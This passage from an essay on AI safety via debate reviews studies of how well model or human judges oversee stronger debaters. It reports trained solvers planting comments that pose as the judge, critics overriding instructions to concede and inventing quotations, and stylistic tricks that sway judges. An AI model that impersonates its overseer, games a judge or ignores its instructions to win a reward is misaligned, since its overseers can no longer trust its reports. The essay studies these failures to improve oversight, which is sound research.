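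It would be better to divide the work by disputed claim. Software could collect every passage about the backup timer from the transcript and the manuals and give them to one reader. A search for the word "timer" would miss a passage that calls it "the secondary cutoff", so each debater should be able to add passages before the reader starts.

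## Whether the right side or the better advocate wins

Debaters find the flaws, pick the passages and correct the summaries, so every shortcut a judge takes depends on how well they do it. They will get better as AI models improve. Supporters of debate expect that improvement to favour the truth, because a stronger debater exposes more of the weaknesses in a false case. Others think the more skilled debater tends to win whichever side it argues, since it can make either answer convincing.

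One way to test whether the better answer or the better debater wins is to hold the same debate twice, with the debaters swapping sides. If the same answer wins both times, its merits probably decided the debate, whereas if the same debater wins both times, the debater's skill did.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, can express both influences. A lead of 400 points gives a player odds of ten to one. Let *A* be the advantage of defending the truth, in rating points, and let *G* be the honest debater's lead in skill, which is negative if the opponent is better. The honest debater then wins with probability

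1/(1 + 10^(−(*A* + *G*)/400)).

| Advantage of the truth | Honest side 200 points stronger | Equal skill | Dishonest side 200 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 200 | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| 400 | 97% | 91% | 76% |

Debaters who improve together stay in the middle column, where the judge becomes more accurate only if the truth's advantage grows. An experiment with copies of one model on both sides can't show what happens in the outer columns.

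### Equally matched debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) looked for that growth in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using models that are now old. Their debaters argued over science fiction stories that the judge could see only through verified quotations. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument. A second model that had not seen the story then picked the most convincing one, so a developer could use this method without knowing the right answers.

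| Help for the judge | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of a debater then faced each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, selection helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers, so judges became less accurate.

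These results support the first hypothesis, but the conditions favoured the honest side. Developers had trained the models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars, and neither side could fake quotations. The honest side also still had to argue well. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

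Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the judge could not see the source article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no benefit over answering alone, and it lowered the accuracy of a judge as capable as the debaters.

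The correct side had an advantage here too, for all five debaters tested. That advantage grew slightly with debater skill on the hidden-article tasks and showed no clear trend on the others. This part of the study used only opening statements, so it couldn't show whether stronger debaters are better at refuting lies. When debaters could pick their own side, they picked the wrong one on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges caught those errors much more often in a debate than with a single consultant, but they also rejected more correct answers.

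### When training rewards winning

Picking the best of 16 arguments changes how a model argues less than training does, because training can teach it tactics it would almost never have tried. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported gains from training, again with stories hidden from the judge. The August 2026 experiment with a critic of mathematics solutions is a harder test, because the debaters trained for longer against a judge who could see everything.

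Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both solver and critic, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts drifted steadily away from the true answers. The solver learned to add comments posing as the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

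With a critic, the solver did not develop this habit, although it still took unjustified shortcuts. Accuracy rose more slowly, partly because half of each training batch went to the critic, and levelled off about 40% of the way through training. The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which was 45% of the gain from training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

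The researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training to find out why progress had stopped. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the training steps, and the solver after about 40%. The researchers could not explain why the solver stopped improving before it matched the model trained on true answers.

In a side experiment, only the critic was trained, using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but this did not make it good at persuading the judge. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

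The results also depended on a length limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, with similar results. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also worry that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

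The length cap protected the judge from a persuasive opponent here, whereas it hurt the side that was right in the example of six points against four. The results differ because a mathematics solution usually fails on one error, which 150 words are enough to describe, and because the solver's own answer had no cap.

Even with the cap, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against the solver. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, and at first they often did. But the reward overrode this instruction during training, and by the end they rarely conceded and argued just like critics instructed only to attack.

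Kenton and colleagues defend this in a separate account of the work, because a developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The critic can therefore behave like a defence lawyer and argue a false case, as long as its attacks lead the solver to write better solutions. They concede that the critic has an advantage, because it sees the solution before attacking, while the solver must prepare for any attack.

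A second experiment from 2026 shows that a solver's answers can improve while the debate gets worse. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier competition problems, with a much weaker Llama model as judge. The solver became more accurate, finishing between a solver trained without a critic and one trained on the true answers. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The same tactic also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

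A solver can improve under such a judge because training compares its attempts with each other. If the judge passes 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn four times the average reward of incorrect ones. That difference is enough for training, but the judge would be useless to the hospital, which needs a verdict on one pump.

The second experiment covered one training run per set-up, so its accuracy figures are tentative. It also differed from the first in several ways. As Kenton and colleagues point out, its model could already solve most of the problems, and the experimenters limited how long it could reason. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, or about 575 words, nearly four times the length of the longest critique in the first experiment. The longer turns may have helped the critic dominate, but neither experiment isolates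 that effect.

A right of reply can make up for some of a judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. When the solver could answer the critique, this weakened judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. The reply helped even though the critic often invented quotations and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

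### Style, length and verdicts

These debaters found their own ways to sway a model judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, planted persuasive tricks in debates and tested them on people. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, over six turns and about 610 to 830 words. The judges read the whole debate but never saw the story.

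Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, in which one side used one of four techniques. Half of the altered versions helped the side that was right. Each of the 369 people judged one debate.

| Technique | Shift toward the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organising later arguments around the opening facts | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Extra words and detail | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
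| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Legal or technical jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| All four combined | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. The shift did not lower judges' average accuracy, which was about 51% with or without the tricks (calculated from the published rates), because the tricks helped the right side as often as the wrong one. Accuracy would fall if only a dishonest debater used them.

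Only about 30% of judges correctly named the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were no better at identifying which side had the wrong answer, so being suspicious of a debater's style evidently doesn't reveal whether its answer is wrong.

Six AI models also judged every debate. They picked the culprit 54% of the time in the ordinary debates, 78% when the culprit's accuser used a trick and 28% when the other side did. These figures greatly exaggerate how easily tricks sway the models, because Liu and colleagues used the same verdicts to choose the debates, keeping an altered debate only if at least one model shifted toward the side using the trick and none shifted away.

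Speaking order appeared to matter more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, but the order was fixed within each story. The right side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

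Defenders of debate have several replies:

- **The opponent could not respond to the trick.** Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. Debate relies on an opponent who exposes bad arguments, and this opponent was answering a different text.
- **The debates carried little information.** Judges did about as well as a coin toss even without any tricks. They could not check a claim against the story, and a judge with nothing solid to go on is more likely to be swayed by style.
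- **The experimenters asked for the tricks.** Liu and colleagues did not test whether debaters would learn to use them.

The first two replies are strong, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a well-designed debate. The third is weaker, because the critics in both training experiments learned similar habits without being asked to.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of that difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest. A checklist that favours one kind of evidence would therefore help judges in some cases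 and mislead them in others.

The extra-words condition is the one most relevant to length limits. It also gave the longer side an additional supporting reason, so the 11-point shift may not come from length alone. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated padding from content by giving five AI judges 50 pairs of answers that should have tied. One answer in each pair was a padded version, nearly three times as long as the other. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

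| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Formatting had a stronger effect than padding. Four of the five judges clearly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76.

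All five models are now old, and newer ones may have different preferences. But an advantage that varies with the judge can't come from the merits of the case. A debater in training would learn to produce whatever its own judge favors, whether padding or brevity. Rules that fix the format and length of each turn could remove some of this advantage, and they would put an honest debater at little disadvantage as long as its point fits.

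### When one side is stronger

Most of these experiments gave both sides the same model, so they reveal little about debates between unequal models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, and considers chains of supervision in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games. These included Mafia, in which players try to identify secret opponents, and a game that involved finding hidden flaws in code.

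A player 400 points behind would normally win about 9% of the time. The win rate in Debate was higher, as one would expect if the truth has an advantage of its own. Even so, oversight failed almost half the time, and it failed more often against stronger systems.

Courts provide evidence about what happens when one human advocate is better than the other. Good lawyers may attract good cases, so comparing winners with losers doesn't show how much the lawyer mattered. The link between long briefs and successful appeals has a similar problem. Assigning cases to lawyers at random solves the selection problem by giving different lawyers the same mix.

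Philadelphia used to assign one in five poor murder defendants to public defenders at random, while the court appointed private lawyers for the rest. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) compared the outcomes in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* Public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%.

Some of that difference reflects preparation rather than skill in argument. The appointed lawyers were poorly paid and worked in relative isolation. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2007), David Abrams and Albert Yoon compared lawyers within one public defender's office in Las Vegas, which also assigned cases at random. On average, clients of lawyers with ten years' experience served sentences 17% shorter than clients of lawyers in their first year.

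Neither study shows which outcomes were right. But if a defendant would be convicted with one lawyer and acquitted with another on the same facts, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. The Philadelphia result therefore implies that some murder verdicts were mistaken, but it doesn't show whether the better lawyers caused or prevented the mistakes.

Copies of one model have equal ability, and equal computing time equalizes their preparation, but one answer can still be easier to argue. AI models wrote both sides of the detective debates, yet among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% found the culprit in the easiest story and only 29% did in the hardest. In the hardest story, the wrong side usually had the more convincing case.

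The wrong side may also have the easier case to summarise. The pump's defender can write "97 of 100 tests passed". The attacker has to explain that all three failures happened in the cold, that the backup timer doesn't work below 5°C and that the hospital keeps pumps in unheated ambulances. If having the simpler case adds 200 points to the defender's rating, and being right adds 200 to the attacker's, the judge will be right half the time, even though the debaters are identical.

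The roles can also be unequal, because a critic that speaks second can adapt its attack to the solution, whichever model plays the part. Swapping the two copies would not reveal either problem, because the same side would win again for reasons other than its merits. To detect them, the hospital would need test cases with known answers, including some where the wrong answer is easier to explain.

### How much the judges read

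The studies limited the exchange in different ways:

| Study | Limit on the debaters | What the judge saw |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 150 words per argument, 900 in all | The whole debate, but only quotations from the story |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds in the main comparison | The whole debate, with the source article hidden in three of nine tasks |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | 50 to 150 words per critique or reply | The problem, the full solution and the whole debate |
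| Liu and colleagues | Six turns, up to about 830 words | The whole debate, but not the story |

In all four, the judge could read everything the debaters exchanged, so none tested a judge who works from excerpts or a summary of a long transcript.

In the 2024 results across nine tasks, the choice of debater affected judges' accuracy more when the source article was hidden, probably because those judges had to rely on the debaters for facts. The two sides in that comparison were evenly matched, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The results suggest that if one side were much stronger, a judge who relied on the debaters for facts would give that side more control over the verdict, whether or not it was right.
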